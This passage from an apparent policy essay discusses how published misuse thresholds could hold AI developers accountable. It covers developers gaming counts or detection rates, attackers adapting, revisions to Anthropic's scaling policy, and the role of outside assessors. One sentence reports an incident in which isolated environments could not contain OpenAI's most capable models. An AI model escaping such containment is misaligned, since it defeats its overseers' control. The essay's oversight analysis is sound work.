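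| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that undermines the justification, or a serious incident | None, but deadlines of days for incident reports |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident, or whatever the developer's own framework requires | None, unless the developer adopts one |

### Gaming and adaptation

A published threshold gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. Staff who have confirmed eight attacks on hospitals may decide that a ninth was not serious enough to count. To prevent this, an outside assessor could classify the cases without knowing the running total. The assessor should also see the rejected cases, because a sudden rise in rejections near the threshold would be suspicious.

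The developer could also reduce the count of confirmed cases by looking less carefully. If its detection probability fell from 40% to 13%, attempts could triple while the count stayed at four. The rule therefore needs a second trigger. For example, the developer could agree to treat its claim as unsupported whenever staff find fewer than 30% of the planted tests.

Attackers may learn from a published rule too. Knowing that the developer will act after nine cases hardly helps an attacker, since attackers do not coordinate and each wants to avoid detection anyway. But a description of how the classifiers recognise an attempt would help them a great deal. The developer can therefore publish the threshold and the action, and deposit the details of the measurement with an assessor before release. A rival or prankster could also stage nine attempts to force the developer to restrict its product,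 which is another reason to investigate each case before counting it.

When attackers change their methods, an old indicator can fail to rise even as the risk grows. The developer could give each rule an expiry date, perhaps six months after release, by which it must renew the rule or replace the indicator. Replacing an indicator on a scheduled date is much less suspicious than replacing it just as it nears its threshold.

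### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

No natural boundary separates eight confirmed cases from nine, but a developer can choose a threshold by comparing how bad a false alarm would be with how bad it would be to miss the higher rate. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the critic is right. Lowering the trigger from nine to eight would then raise the chance of a false alarm in a quarter by 2.7 percentage points and reduce the chance of a miss by 0.7 points. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. By the same reasoning, ten would be better than nine if a miss were less than about 1.4 times as bad.

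A trigger at nine therefore implies that the developer considers a miss only slightly, or a few times, worse than a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is 20 times worse should choose seven, which would cause false alarms in 11% of quarters if the developer's claim is true. The public and the developer will probably prefer different thresholds, because a miss mostly harms the public and a false alarm mostly harms the developer. Publishing a threshold at least lets outsiders see how the developer weighed these harms, which they can't learn from a promise to act if the risk becomes too high.

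### Rules that the developer can rewrite

A developer can also change its rule. Anthropic revised its policy four times in less than five months, from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July. Some revisions tightened the policy, such as the one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others changed the thresholds, including those for novel weapons in May and for automated research in July.

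The larger change came with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic decides what counts as a strong argument for safety and can change the policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. He writes that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself if the matter is important enough to it.

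Earlier versions contained more numbers, and Anthropic's experience with them supports both sides. It had promised to evaluate its models every three months. In 2024, it admitted that it had completed one round three days late, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had led staff to run frequent evaluations when they could have been improving their methods, which may well be true. But outsiders could recognise the delay as a breach only because the rule contained a number.

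Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy, and the company publishes each new version with a list of the differences. But it may publish them as late as the day the new version takes effect, so it could in principle change a threshold while an indicator was approaching it. A developer could prevent this by agreeing to apply changes only from the next quarter, or only to the next model. If it also kept reporting results under the old rule for a year, readers could see whether the old rule would have triggered an alarm that the new one didn't.

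### The case for flexibility

Fixed rules cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance partly because they might miss new risks and partly because its most accurate tests change often. OpenAI had a similar experience in July 2026, when an incident involving the company Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to most uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, although a rule about confirmed misuse would not have required it to.

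A rule that companies abandon when it becomes burdensome may also be worse than no rule, if people have relied on it. GovAI, a research organisation, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account.

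These are good reasons not to fix every response in advance, but much weaker reasons not to fix what would refute an estimate. After nine confirmed attacks, the best response may depend on who the attackers were, what rival models offer and how many hospitals use the model for their own defence. These factors don't affect whether the developer was right to expect four attacks. The developer could therefore promise to withdraw the estimate automatically and leave the response to its executives, who would have to explain publicly any decision to keep selling the model without an estimate. A fixed trigger also does not stop anyone from acting earlier on other evidence.

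### Outside assessors

Someone outside the company has to confirm whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic's criteria for external reviewers are a reasonable starting point. Reviewers must have experience with dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in the company and good reasons to be candid. Anthropic's policy requires a full review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A separate, roughly annual review examines whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right. OpenAI's framework is looser still, since it provides only that the company "may" ask outside experts for input.

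The schedule is also too slow for most revision rules. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving one. An assessor who first learned of the ninth hospital attack from such a report might confirm it long after the 30-day deadline in the example had passed. To check such a rule, assessors would need case counts and planted test results as they come in, and permission to announce a crossed threshold before the company decides what to do.
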